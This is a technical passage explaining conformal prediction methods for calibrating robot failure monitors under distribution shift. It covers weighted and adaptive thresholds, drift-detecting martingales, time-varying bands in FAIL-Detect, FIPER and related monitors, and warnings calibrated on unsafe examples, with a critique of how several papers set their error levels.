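If an engineer knows how conditions have changed, the old runs may still be usable. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration run by how common its conditions are now, divided by how common they were during calibration. The threshold becomes the lowest score at which the runs scoring at or below it hold a share 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new run, which the method places above every calibration score.

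In a hypothetical example, the calibration set has 20 successes, 16 by day and 4 by night, from a period when 80% of successes were by day. Successes are now split evenly between day and night. Night runs are therefore 2.5 times as common among successes as before, and day runs 0.625 times as common, so each night run gets four times the weight of a day run. The three highest scores are 6.2 (night), 5.8 (night) and 5.1 (day). At α = 0.15, the ordinary unweighted method sets the threshold at the 18th-lowest score, which is 5.1.

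For a new night run, the total weight is 16 + 16 + 4 = 36, and the runs scoring at or below the threshold must have a combined weight of at least 30.6. The runs scoring up to 5.8 have a combined weight of only 28, so the threshold rises to 6.2. At α = 0.10, the required weight would be 32.4, but all 20 runs together weigh only 32, so the threshold would be infinite.

Unequal weights make a calibration set behave like a smaller one. A common estimate of its effective size is (Σw)²/Σw², which is 12.8 for these 20 runs. With only seven runs, the threshold at the 85% level becomes infinite once the new run's weight exceeds the average calibration weight by about 24%.

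Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, aiming for 90% coverage. Ordinary calibration covered 90.2% of test cases from the original distribution but only 82.2% after they changed the mix of test cases. The correct weights brought coverage back to 90.8%, and weights estimated from the data gave 91.0%. These data have only five input variables, whereas a video has far too many to estimate the weights reliably. When the change is in a simpler recorded condition, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest basing the weights on that condition instead. For the robot, this might be the time of day.

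The method assumes that successful runs under each condition look the same as before and that only the mix of conditions has changed. That could be true of day and night shifts, but not of a worn gripper, which alters the runs under every condition. The method also can't help with a new kind of lamp that no calibration run contains. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the new mix must also be fixed in advance, independently of the calibration data. A technician who learns to avoid whatever sets off the alarm would violate this requirement.

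The engineer needs only a sample of new inputs, without a success or failure label for each run. A classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and its odds that an input is new serve as that input's weight. For a success threshold, though, the new sample should consist of successes. If it includes many runs with dropped cables, old successes that resemble those runs will get more weight.

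### Moving the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès take a different approach in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). They leave the cause of the shift open and correct the error level after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target level, αₜ is the current level and γ is the step size. For the success threshold, errₜ is 1 if the monitor flagged a successful run and 0 if it accepted one. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a false alarm lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.055, which raises the threshold. Each accepted success then adds 0.005, so nine of them cancel one false alarm. If more than one in ten successful runs continue to be flagged, the level keeps falling.

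The method guarantees that the false-alarm rate, averaged over time, approaches the target in the long run even if the distribution keeps changing. A single week can still contain many false alarms. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) notes that a small step makes the method slow to adapt, and that several later variants try to address this. A large step makes the threshold fluctuate.

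With only seven stored scores, the threshold would swing severely. With a target of α = 0.15 and a step size of γ = 0.05, one false alarm lowers the level from 0.15 to 0.1075. Seven scores give a finite threshold only at 0.125 or above, so the monitor would accept every run, including one with a dropped cable, until three more successes raised the level again. The engineer should add each new confirmed success to the stored scores. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) often uses only the most recent scores, which also lets the stored scores follow the drift.

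The harder requirement is feedback on whether each run succeeded. For completed runs, the remote technician can see whether the cable went in. But if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody learns whether the flagged runs would have succeeded, and the update misses the cases that count as errors. One option is to let a few flagged runs continue when a dropped cable would do no harm.

With a second threshold for known failures, the update would need confirmed failures too. If one run in 20 fails, the failure threshold gets one correction for every 19 to the success threshold.

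The method also can't distinguish a harmless shift from a dangerous one. Suppose a worn gripper holds cables less firmly over time but hasn't dropped one yet. Every run still counts as a success, so the threshold rises with the scores and the monitor comes to classify the weakening grip as normal.

### Betting that something has changed

A drift test would warn the engineer about that gripper without changing the threshold. The martingales that Ho and colleagues propose for their gauge robot are drift tests, and *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses them to decide when a model needs retraining.

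The test works like a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Each new run gets a conformal p-value from a comparison with all the runs before it, with ties broken at random. If the runs are exchangeable, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The capital is then multiplied by a factor that averages 1 over that range, for example

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ × (1.5 − pₜ).

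A strange run with p = 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and an ordinary one with p = 0.8 multiplies it by 0.7. While the runs stay exchangeable, no betting rule makes a profit on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the lamps change and every new run has a p-value near 0.1, the capital passes 20 after nine runs.

That speed depends on when the change comes. While the runs are exchangeable, this bet typically loses about 4% of its capital per run, so after 50 ordinary runs the capital has fallen to roughly 0.1, and the same change then takes about 16 runs to detect. If the change goes undetected for long enough, the test may never detect it, because the new runs join the history and gradually stop looking unusual.

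*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) contrasts this approach with the cumulative sum, which the valve monitor used. The standard version requires strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, whereas the betting test requires no model of either. However, a bet on small p-values is designed to detect only one kind of change. If dimmer lamps lowered all the scores, the p-values would be high and the gambler would lose money, so the engineer would need a second bet on large p-values.

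The bets must also use only the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if the gambler may use the full data, every fair game against exchangeability leaves the capital constant, so the test cannot detect anything.

This test needs the least feedback of the three methods because it can run on the scores of all completed runs without anyone checking the outcomes. Used this way, however, it would respond to a rise in dropped cables as well as to a change in the lighting. To learn whether the success threshold is out of date, the engineer should include only confirmed successes. After a warning, the engineer still has to record at least six successes under the new conditions for an 85% threshold.

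## Manipulation robots with thresholds that change over time

The cable robot compares every score in a run with the same threshold, which has to lie above the highest score of most normal runs. In a long task, that highest score often comes from one difficult stage, such as gripping a small part, and normal scores in easier stages may be far lower. If the robot drops the part while carrying it, the score can rise to several times its usual level for that stage and still stay below the threshold. The limit on false alarms still holds, but the monitor misses failures that it could have caught.

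### Building the band

A *functional conformal band* gives each time step its own threshold but keeps one error level for the whole run. Jacopo Diquigiovanni, Matteo Fontana and Simone Vantini developed it for curves in general. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) apply it to robot arms in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, using a monitor called FAIL-Detect. Only high scores are suspicious, so the band needs only an upper edge. The engineer builds the band from successful runs.

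1. Split the runs at random into group A and group B.
2. Average the scores of group A at each time step t. This gives the mean μ(t).
3. Use group A again to choose a scaling function s(t), which says how much normal scores vary at that step.
4. For each run in group B, work out (score − μ(t))/s(t) at every step and keep the largest value. This is the run's largest scaled deviation.
5. Sort these values for the n runs in group B and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as h. The threshold at step t is μ(t) + h × s(t).

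Suppose a robot reaches for a cup, grasps it and puts it down, with one score for each stage. All the numbers are invented.

| Run | Reach | Grasp | Put down | Largest scaled deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | |
| A2 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | |
| A3 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | |
| B1 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 1.5 | 10.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| B3 | 2.2 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| B4 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

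The means of group A are 2, 8 and 3. If s(t) is the largest distance from the mean at each stage, the scales are 1, 2 and 1. Run B2 is 2.4 above the mean during the grasp, which is 1.2 after scaling. With α = 0.20, the rank is ⌈5 × 0.80⌉ = 4, so h is the highest of the four deviations, 1.5. The thresholds are therefore 3.5 for reaching, 11 for grasping and 4.5 for putting down.

Now the robot knocks the cup over while putting it down, and the scores are 2.4, 9.0 and 6.0. The last score is above its threshold of 4.5, so the monitor raises an alarm. A constant threshold based on the highest scores of all seven runs would be 10.4, and the monitor would raise no alarm for this run.

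A run stays within the band at every step if and only if its largest scaled deviation is at most h. The method thus reduces each run to one number, as the gauge robot's monitor does, and the rank argument applies to group B and the new run. Group A must be left out of the ranking because the mean and the scale fit it too well. Its largest scaled deviations are −1, 0 and 1, and none could have exceeded 1. Two of the four runs in group B exceed 1.

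Xu and colleagues use two scaling functions. One is constant, so the threshold stays at a fixed height above the mean. The other, as in the example, is the largest distance from the mean at each step after removing the most extreme runs of group A. Their printed formula subtracts the score from the mean, which would measure how far a run's score falls below the mean. This is probably a mistake, since their alarms respond to high scores.

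### Why separate thresholds for each step fail

Using only the 95% quantile of the calibration scores at each step as the threshold would be simpler, but a successful run would then have a new chance of a false alarm at every step. If a run had 50 steps with independent scores, 92% of successful runs (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) would trigger at least one alarm. Scores at neighbouring steps are usually similar, so the real rate will be lower, but this method doesn't guarantee that it stays near 5%.

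The engineer could divide the error level by the number of steps, which limits the total error to 5% however the scores depend on each other. Each step would then have an error level of 0.1%, so a finite threshold would require 999 calibration runs. The band needs only 19 runs in group B for the same 5%, because it uses one score per run, taken at the run's worst step.

### FAIL-Detect

The robots in these studies follow *policies*, networks that learn from human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements. Xu and colleagues compared nine scores for monitoring such policies. Their own, logpZO, is the flow-model score that came second in the cable test. The flow model learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise. Familiar observations should become noise that follows a standard bell curve, and unfamiliar ones tend to land further from the center, so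 the score is the squared length of the noise vector.

The main baseline was STAC, a temporal-consistency detector by Christopher Agia and colleagues. A policy plans several movements ahead and replans before it has carried them all out, so consecutive plans overlap. At each step, STAC samples a batch of plans (256 in this test) and measures how much the overlapping parts of two consecutive batches differ. It adds up these differences over the run and compares the total with a constant threshold set from successful runs.

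In simulation, robots put a square nut on a peg, moved a can, passed a hammer between two arms and assembled a frame. Xu and colleagues created the novel condition by shifting a camera 10 cm upwards mid-run. On hardware, a two-armed Franka robot folded a towel and wiped up a spill. For the novel conditions there, the researchers disturbed the towel during folding, started with it crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or replaced the cleaning cloth with a green one that was not in the policy's training data.

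Xu and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes accepted, for which guessing gives 50%. The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. An engineer, who has to pick one score in advance, would probably do worse. LogpZO was the safest choice, since it was among the top three in 11 of 16 comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on hardware. STAC was among the top three in 9 of the 16 simulation comparisons, but it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 for logpZO, so they left it out of the hardware tests.

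STAC also raised its alarms late. On average, they came at step 352 on the nut task, where a successful run took 151 steps. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a band, the average alarm time fell to step 119. Detection became faster in all eight simulated settings, and their weighted accuracy measure rose in five and fell in three. As printed, that measure oddly weights the detection rate for failures by the share of *successes*, so it isn't the share of runs that the monitor gets right.

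In the hardware tests, when the calibration runs came only from ordinary conditions, most scores did worse under new conditions even with a band, and some monitors flagged nearly every successful run. The robot could still fold a crumpled towel, for example, but more slowly and with jerkier movements. Xu and colleagues suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures, but that would change the definition of failure to suit the monitor. They also tried a separate band for each condition, calibrated on successes under that condition, but this works only for conditions the engineer has foreseen.

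### FIPER and novel runs that succeed

A monitor that only measures novelty will stop novel runs that would have succeeded. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor called FIPER that raises an alarm only when the observations are unusual and the policy is also uncertain what to do. If the robot finds a rope in an unfamiliar position but its plans still agree with each other, it carries on.

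To detect unusual observations, they use two networks. One keeps random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs should differ more on unfamiliar observations than on familiar ones, and the size of the difference is the score. Both networks receive the policy's compressed version of the image, which should leave out details that don't matter for the task.

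For uncertain actions, they sample between 30 and 256 plans from the policy and measure their *entropy*, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups. They divide space into cells and compute the share p of plans that put the gripper in each cell at a given moment. The entropy is −Σ p log₂ p. If 16 of 32 plans pass to the left of an obstacle through one cell and 16 pass to the right through another, the entropy is 1 bit. If the 32 plans spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits. Variance could rank these two cases the other way round, because the left and right routes may be far apart even though both are good.

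STAC handles such choices badly. When the robot commits to one route, its new plans differ from the old ones, and STAC counts the change as inconsistency. On a block-sorting task, it detected only 9% of failures, while entropy alone detected 76%.

Römer and colleagues sum each score over a recent window, so one odd frame rarely triggers an alarm. They calibrate each sum on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The simulated robots sorted blocks, stacked blocks and pushed a T-shaped object into place. One real robot folded a rope into a pretzel and another pushed a chair under a table.

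Averaged over the five tasks, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. It caught 92% of failures, on average after 30% of the maximum run length, but it also flagged 35% of successful runs. A second comparison shows how much these results depend on the threshold and on whether the alarm needs both signals or only one.

| Alarm needs | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Time to alarm |
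|---|---|---|---|---|
| both signals | band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| both signals | constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| both signals | separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| either signal | band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
| either signal | constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| either signal | separate for each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |

The main results come from the third row, which uses a separate threshold for each step, and Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their false-alarm bound doesn't cover such thresholds. They chose this threshold type and the window lengths because they gave the best combination of accuracy and speed on the test tasks. In the main text, they define the threshold as a quantile of the calibration scores at each step, but in the appendix they define it as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, with the multiple taken from a normal distribution. Under the appendix definition,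 even the false-alarm rate for a single step depends on the shape of the score distribution.

With the band, FIPER catches 13 percentage points more failures than with a constant threshold and accepts 3 points fewer successes. The band relies on every successful run going through its stages at about the same time. If the robot needs a second attempt to grasp a block, the rest of the run is late, and normal scores for carrying the block may exceed the threshold set for a later stage. Römer and colleagues therefore recommend a constant threshold when demonstrations differ a lot in timing. Runs of unequal length are also a problem because few calibration runs reach the last steps.

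A successful run triggers the combined alarm only if it exceeds both thresholds, so it can't do so more often than it exceeds either one. If each threshold has an error level of 5%, the combined rate is at most 5%, while an alarm that needs only one signal could reach 10%. These limits don't cover novel successes, the cases Römer and colleagues designed the combination for, so only tests can show whether it helps with them.

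The rope and chair tasks provide the best evidence, because all 20 test runs of each began in an unfamiliar condition. Their acceptance rates are therefore acceptance rates for novel successes.

| Successes accepted | Unusual observations alone | Uncertain actions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope | 67% | 64% | 70% |
| Chair | 61% | 60% | 93% |

The combination helped a lot with the chair but hardly at all with the rope. In simulation, it accepted at most 3 points more successes than the uncertain-actions signal alone. About three quarters of its average gain over that signal comes from the chair, where only about 13 of the test runs were successes. So requiring both signals can save novel runs from rejection, but there is little evidence that it usually does.

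The combination also misses a failure if either signal stays low. A policy that confidently grasps the wrong block in a familiar scene may raise neither signal. *Robot-WATCHDOG* criticises such combinations as brittle for similar reasons.

### Misplaced objects and very long tasks

The detector in *Robot-WATCHDOG* is designed to detect failures where the movement and the image both seem normal but an object ends up in the wrong place. It tracks the gripper and every relevant object. Its best-performing score adds up how far each object strays from the nearest demonstrated path and how much the objects' movements, taken together, differ from those in the demonstrations. In one example, the detector identifies a misplaced cup during table setting, although each path looks ordinary on its own.

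The evaluation uses the Matthews correlation between alarms and true failures, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor. After calibration, the method scored 0.68 on a public set of four tasks and 0.64 on two new tasks, while the best competing methods scored 0.22 and 0.33. The method tracks only the centre of each object, so it can't detect that a cup is upside down if the cup is in the right place.

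Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, monitor much longer tasks. Their world model predicts the next compressed video frames from the current ones and the policy's planned actions. A second network takes the predictions made so far and returns a failure score between 0 and 1. They train it on both successful and failed runs, using only each run's final outcome as a label. They then set a band from successful runs alone.

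The table compares balanced accuracy on three groups of simulated tasks. SAFE also learns from failures, but it uses the policy's internal signals. The gauge monitor is Ho and colleagues' monitor without its failure model, using whichever of its scores performed best.

| Tasks | Average steps | Foresight | SAFE | Gauge monitor | FAIL-Detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | 253 | 94% | 88% | 81% | 82% |
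| Stacking and packing | 1,484 | 80% | 74% | 77% | 50% |
| Household | 8,557 | 78% | 64% | 60% | 52% |

The last two monitors learn only from successes, which gives Foresight an advantage over them. Its lead also depends on the choice of thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report a second measure that needs no threshold, the chance that a failed run has a higher maximum score than a successful one. On this measure, Foresight's lead over SAFE in household tasks shrinks from 14 points to 4, and in tabletop tasks Foresight falls 2 points behind.

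Novel successes are a problem here too. When Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on runs of one policy and tested it on runs of another that was better at recovering from mistakes, balanced accuracy was only 52%. They suggest that the detector mistook recoveries for failures, for instance when the robot missed a toy lion, picked up a banana and then went back for the lion. Balanced accuracy was 82% when they swapped the training and test policies.

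### How the error levels were set

The band's guarantee requires an error level fixed in advance, the corrected rank, and calibration runs that were not used to fit the score, the mean or the scale. The four monitors depart from these requirements in different ways.

| Monitor | Calibration runs | Error level | Rank for the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | 70–693 simulated successes or 12–23 real ones in group B | 0.05 | uncorrected |
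| FIPER | 50 simulated or 10 real successes | average over 0.01–0.10 | uncorrected |
| Foresight | roughly 10–25 successes | 0.02 or 0.20 | uncorrected |
| Robot-WATCHDOG | expert demonstrations | average over 0.80–0.95 | uncorrected |

The missing correction matters most for the smallest calibration sets. With 12 runs, as in one of the spill tests, the uncorrected rank for α = 0.05 selects the highest deviation, so the false-alarm limit is 1/13, or 7.7%, rather than 5%. Xu and colleagues noticed a symptom of this on hardware, where changing α made little difference because small values of α all selected the same quantile.

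Römer and colleagues give the corrected formula for their constant threshold, but their results can't come from it. With 10 calibration runs, the formula gives a finite threshold only for error levels of at least 1/11, so the detector would never raise an alarm at nine of the ten levels they averaged over. But STAC with a constant threshold caught 100% of the chair failures on average, so they must have used a finite threshold at those levels, perhaps the highest calibration score. They also trained the observation score on the calibration runs, and they concede that a rigorous bound would need separate runs.

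The average error level in their tests was 5.5%, but the band flagged 16% of successes and the constant threshold flagged 13%. They attribute the excess to the novel test runs and suspect that the shared training data and the small calibration sets contributed.

For Foresight, the stated data splits imply about 25 calibration successes for the tabletop tasks and 10 for stacking and packing. Both groups of tasks used α = 0.02, which needs at least 49 successes. Using the highest calibration deviation as the threshold instead gives limits of 3.8% and 9.1% on the expected false-alarm rate. These limits are too low, because Zhang and colleagues calculate the mean, the scale and the quantile from the same runs. With 10 runs, each one pulls the mean towards itself, so it lies 10% closer to the mean than to the average of the other nine, while a new run has no effect on the mean. The world model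 had also trained on the calibration runs.

For each method, Zhang and colleagues tried 15 values of α from 0.02 to 0.90 and kept the one with the best balanced accuracy across the three cross-validation folds. The reported results seem to come from the same folds. The rank argument holds only if the error level doesn't depend on the calibration scores, but a level chosen this way depends on how well the resulting thresholds performed. The chosen α probably did best partly by luck, so new successes may trigger more alarms than α allows, and the reported accuracy is likely to be a little high.

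Tuning α can also allow more unnecessary stops than the operator, who sets α to limit them, can tolerate. For household tasks, the best balanced accuracy came at α = 0.20, which allows one successful run in five to trigger an alarm. An engineer who wants to tune α can choose it on one set of runs and then calibrate on new successes, so that the guarantee holds at the chosen level.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* averages its calibrated results over error levels from 0.80 to 0.95. Even with the correction, the bound would allow 80% to 95% of successful runs to trigger an alarm at some point. The paper's best score performed best at error levels between 0.05 and 0.15, well below the averaged range. Its other score, a network that predicts where objects will move, was competitive only at 0.85 and above.

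The paper also reports that the measured alarm rates don't match α, since the monitor flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal steps at α = 0.05 and 10% to 15% at α = 0.99. But these rates count steps, while the band limits the share of *runs* with at least one alarm. If 5% of successful runs leave the band, each for a tenth of its length, the monitor flags only 0.5% of steps, even though the share of runs with an alarm is exactly the intended 5%. Checking the calibration would require counting the successful runs with at least one alarm.

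### What calibration on successes leaves open

As with the cable robot, calibrating on successes limits false alarms but not missed failures, and an alarm doesn't show whether a failure is known or novel. FIPER's two signals don't distinguish known from novel failures either, because both kinds can combine unusual observations with uncertain actions.

Römer and colleagues deliberately accept having no bound on missed failures, because such a bound would require examples of failures, and producing them can endanger the robot and its surroundings. They add that a robot can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect a complete set of examples. Xu and colleagues make the same argument. A single policy for the nut task let the nut slip early, let it slip late, left it tilted on the peg or never picked it up, and a classifier trained on some of these failures might not recognise the others.

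The danger of causing failures is a good reason to avoid collecting them on real hardware, but it doesn't apply in simulation, where the frame-assembly task alone produced about 940 failures in 2,000 runs with the shifted camera. The variety of failures is a problem even in simulation, because a bound computed from recorded failures would cover only failures like those recorded, though that would still be better than no bound.

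Neither reason explains the omission in Foresight, because Zhang and colleagues already collect failures to train their score. Their calibration split for the household tasks should contain about 17 failed runs, which they don't use to set the threshold. Nine would be enough to set a failure threshold at an error level of 10%.

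## Warning systems calibrated on unsafe examples

An engineer who has recorded a few dozen failures can use them to limit missed failures directly. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023, first posted in 2021) do this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* for a system that warns drivers when another vehicle is about to come too close. Their method uses only the failure threshold from the two-threshold monitor described earlier. It limits missed failures, meaning unsafe situations that trigger no alert, to a chosen share of all unsafe situations, but it does not limit false alarms.

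### Calibrating on predicted gaps

A situation is unsafe if the gap to the other vehicle will soon be too small. The warning system can't measure a future gap, so Luo and colleagues use a simulator to predict how the traffic will move.

1. Choose a limit, say 3 metres, below which a gap counts as unsafe.
2. Run the simulator on past situations and record the predicted gap next to the actual one.
3. Keep only the M situations whose actual gap was unsafe, and sort their *predicted* gaps from smallest to largest.
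4. Choose an error level α for missed failures and take the predicted gap at rank ⌈(M + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold.
5. Alert the driver whenever a new predicted gap is at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are eleven unsafe situations, with these invented predictions in metres:

0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1, 3.7, 4.4, 5.8, 9.0

With α = 0.20 the rank is ⌈12 × 0.80⌉ = 10, so the threshold is 5.8 metres. A perfect simulator would have predicted less than 3 metres in all eleven cases, so a threshold of 3 metres would have worked. This simulator predicted a safe gap in five of them. The threshold has to be higher to compensate for such errors, so the driver also gets alerts in situations that turn out to be safe.

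The guarantee follows from the usual rank argument, with unsafe situations as the reference group and the predicted gap as the nonconformity score. It holds however bad the simulator is, and a better simulator only reduces false alarms.

Luo and colleagues' formula gives the same rank as the ordinary rule, or one higher when (M + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number. It therefore requires more than 1/α − 1 unsafe examples. For α = 0.05, that is at least 20, compared with 19 under the ordinary rule. In practice, they recommend about 1.5/α − 1, or roughly 30 in this case.

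They also prove that with too few unsafe examples, any rule that uses only the order of the scores must raise false alarms in at least a share 1 − (M + 1)α of safe situations. With 9 unsafe examples and α = 0.05, that is at least half. A threshold set at the highest of the nine scores misses 10% of new unsafe situations on average. To halve that, the system can raise an alert half the time regardless of the score, but this also causes false alarms in half of all safe situations.

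### Driving and grasping tests

The measured error rates are now mostly of historical interest because they depend on prediction models from 2019 and 2020. For driving, Luo and colleagues used Trajectron++, an existing model for predicting traffic movements, on two public datasets, one with 952 scenes from Boston and Singapore and the other with about 16,000 scenes. They took one vehicle's path from each scene, since paths within a scene depend on each other. Calibration used only about 50 to 70 unsafe examples.

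For grasping, a network took an object and a planned grip as input and predicted the probability that the robot would pick the object up. The system raised an alert when that probability was too low.

| Test | Target for missed failures | Measured missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 952 scenes | 5% | within the theoretical limit | well below 1% |
| Grasping | 5% | 5% | 11% |
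| Grasping | 10% | 10% | 4% |

Luo and colleagues then replaced the grasping score with random numbers. Missed failures stayed within the limit, but the system raised false alarms for 90% to 95% of successful grasps, as the rank argument implies for a useless score.

As in the cable test, shuffling made the calibration and test examples exchangeable. The results confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show that a threshold calibrated in one city would work in another.

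### One threshold for a whole fleet

The limit on missed failures holds on average over calibration sets. Luo and colleagues argue that this is good enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. They concede that it is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because failures may be correlated. Calibration is one source of correlation, because if every car uses the same threshold and it is too low, they all miss too many unsafe situations.

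To show that this is not a serious concern, they repeated the calibration on 100 random splits of the larger driving dataset and reported the variance of the missed-failure rate. At a target of 6%, they call the variance of 0.0014 very low, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. A typical split therefore missed between about 2% and 10% of failures. At a target of 2%, the standard deviation was 3.1 points, more than the target itself. Some of this spread comes from the small test sets, and the rest comes from the thresholds.

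Farid and colleagues showed the same spread in the toy problem mentioned earlier. The robot's true state is the sum of an observation and a hidden disturbance, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the robot fails when the sum exceeds a cut-off. A detector receives only the observation. Detectors one standard deviation worse than average exceeded the 5% target. An engineer with a single dataset can't know whether the resulting detector meets that target.

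### The PAC-Bayes bound

For their PAC-Bayes bound, Farid and colleagues train a neural network to predict failures, but they don't settle on a single set of weights. Training produces a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, and the robot draws a network from it. The bound compares this distribution with a starting distribution fixed on separate data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the N training runs,

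true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point. A network that has only memorised its training runs has a low training error, but its KL is usually large, which keeps the bound high.

The square-root term is a margin added so that the bound holds with high probability. Even if KL were zero, with δ = 0.01 the term would add 2.2 percentage points for 10,000 runs and 19.5 points for 100. A bound of this form therefore can't certify a 5% error rate from a few dozen failures.

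Farid and colleagues used 20,000 simulated environments for the drone and 10,000 for a robot arm that lifts mugs. In both cases, they used half of the environments to set the starting distribution. "Error" in the table is the share of all runs that were either missed failures or false alarms.

| Task | Runs that fail | Bound on error | Measured error in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, randomly placed obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% |
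| Drone, obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% |
| Mugs, best control policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Mugs, middling policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% |
| Mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% |

The bounds are close to the measured errors, but they limit missed failures only loosely when failures are rare. With the best mug policy, a detector that never raised an alarm would have an error of only 12.4%. A bound of 8.7% would still allow a detector to miss 70% of the failures.

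Farid and colleagues recognise this problem and derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms. An engineer can also give missed failures more weight in training, though this produces more false alarms. Both bounds depend on how many examples the rarer class has, and Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a 99.9% success rate might need a very large training set. Even 20,000 environments would contain only about 20 failures at that rate.

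In 30 flights with a real drone, the detector caught all 11 crashes and raised 3 false alarms in 19 safe flights. With so few crashes, the true share of failures it misses could be as high as about 26%.

### A stricter rank for the deployed detector

Conformal calibration can also give a guarantee that holds for most datasets, with a much smaller tradeoff. The engineer uses the stricter rank from Zwart's correction, this time on unsafe examples. With 60 unsafe examples and a 5% target, the ordinary rank is ⌈61 × 0.95⌉ = 58.

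| Rank used as threshold | Average share missed | Chance that the deployed detector misses more than 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 4.9% | 42% |
| 59 | 3.3% | 19% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 5% |

The last column is a binomial probability, calculated the same way as for the gauge robot's thresholds. An engineer who wants 90% confidence has to use rank 60, the highest score.

The drawback is more false alarms, and how many more depends on the scores. With the eleven gaps above, moving up one rank would raise the threshold from 5.8 to 9.0 metres.

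At a target miss rate of 5%, 90% confidence requires at least 45 unsafe examples and 95% confidence requires at least 59. Luo and colleagues use a general inequality that requires far more, ln(1/δ)/(2α²) examples, which is 461 for 90% confidence. They call it the tightest possible apart from constant factors. This number is too high for a detector that misses few or none of its examples, because error rates near zero vary much less than the inequality allows for.

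Farid and colleagues write that a version of conformal prediction with high confidence is computationally intractable except in very simple settings. But for a single threshold, it takes only one binomial sum. The examples have to be independent, not just exchangeable, but the PAC-Bayes bound requires that too.

### Learning from a person who stops the robot

Luo and colleagues' method needs a formula for danger, such as a gap in metres. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) replaces the formula with a person who watches simulated runs and stops each one when it starts to look unsafe. The robot's state at that moment (for example, its position, angle and speed) becomes an unsafe example. The nonconformity score of a new state is its distance from the nearest unsafe example, and the robot raises an alert when this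 distance is small.

The same examples define the danger zone and set its size, so the engineer doesn't have to hold any out. For each unsafe example, the engineer measures the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others, then sorts these distances in increasing order and takes the one at the usual rank as the threshold. Suppose a person stopped a robot on a straight track at 1.0, 1.4, 2.1, 4.0 and 4.3 metres. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.4, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3 metres. With α = 0.20 the rank is ⌈6 × 0.80⌉ = 5, so the robot raises an alert within 0.7 metres of any of the five positions.

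Reusing data normally breaks the guarantee, but here the method scores each example as if it were the new one. Strictly, the new state should also count as a possible neighbour of the old ones. Including it could only shorten their distances, so leaving it out never makes the threshold too small.

The limit for single states also applies to whole runs. If the robot gave no alert during an unsafe run, it gave none at the moment when the person would have stopped it, and an alert is missing at that moment in at most a share α of unsafe runs on average. But the limit doesn't guarantee an early alert. An alert at the last moment counts as a success, and so does an unrelated false alarm a minute earlier. To get earlier alerts, the engineer can mark a state several steps before the failure.

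Feldman and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone whose controller had no information about four obstacles and crashed in 52% of runs. They used 25 unsafe examples and improved the score by subtracting the distance to the nearest *safe* state. Over 20 repetitions with 500 test runs each, the share of missed failures stayed within the limit. They also trained standard classifiers on 15 of the unsafe examples and calibrated them on the other 10. The nearest-neighbour method raised about as many false alarms as a random forest and fewer than the other classifiers.

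In a second test, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The system received only camera images, compressed to 400 numbers, and again kept missed failures within the limit on average. However, the limit applies to failures as that person judged them. If two people disagree about what is unsafe, Feldman and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate danger zone for each person and raising an alert when an input falls in either zone.

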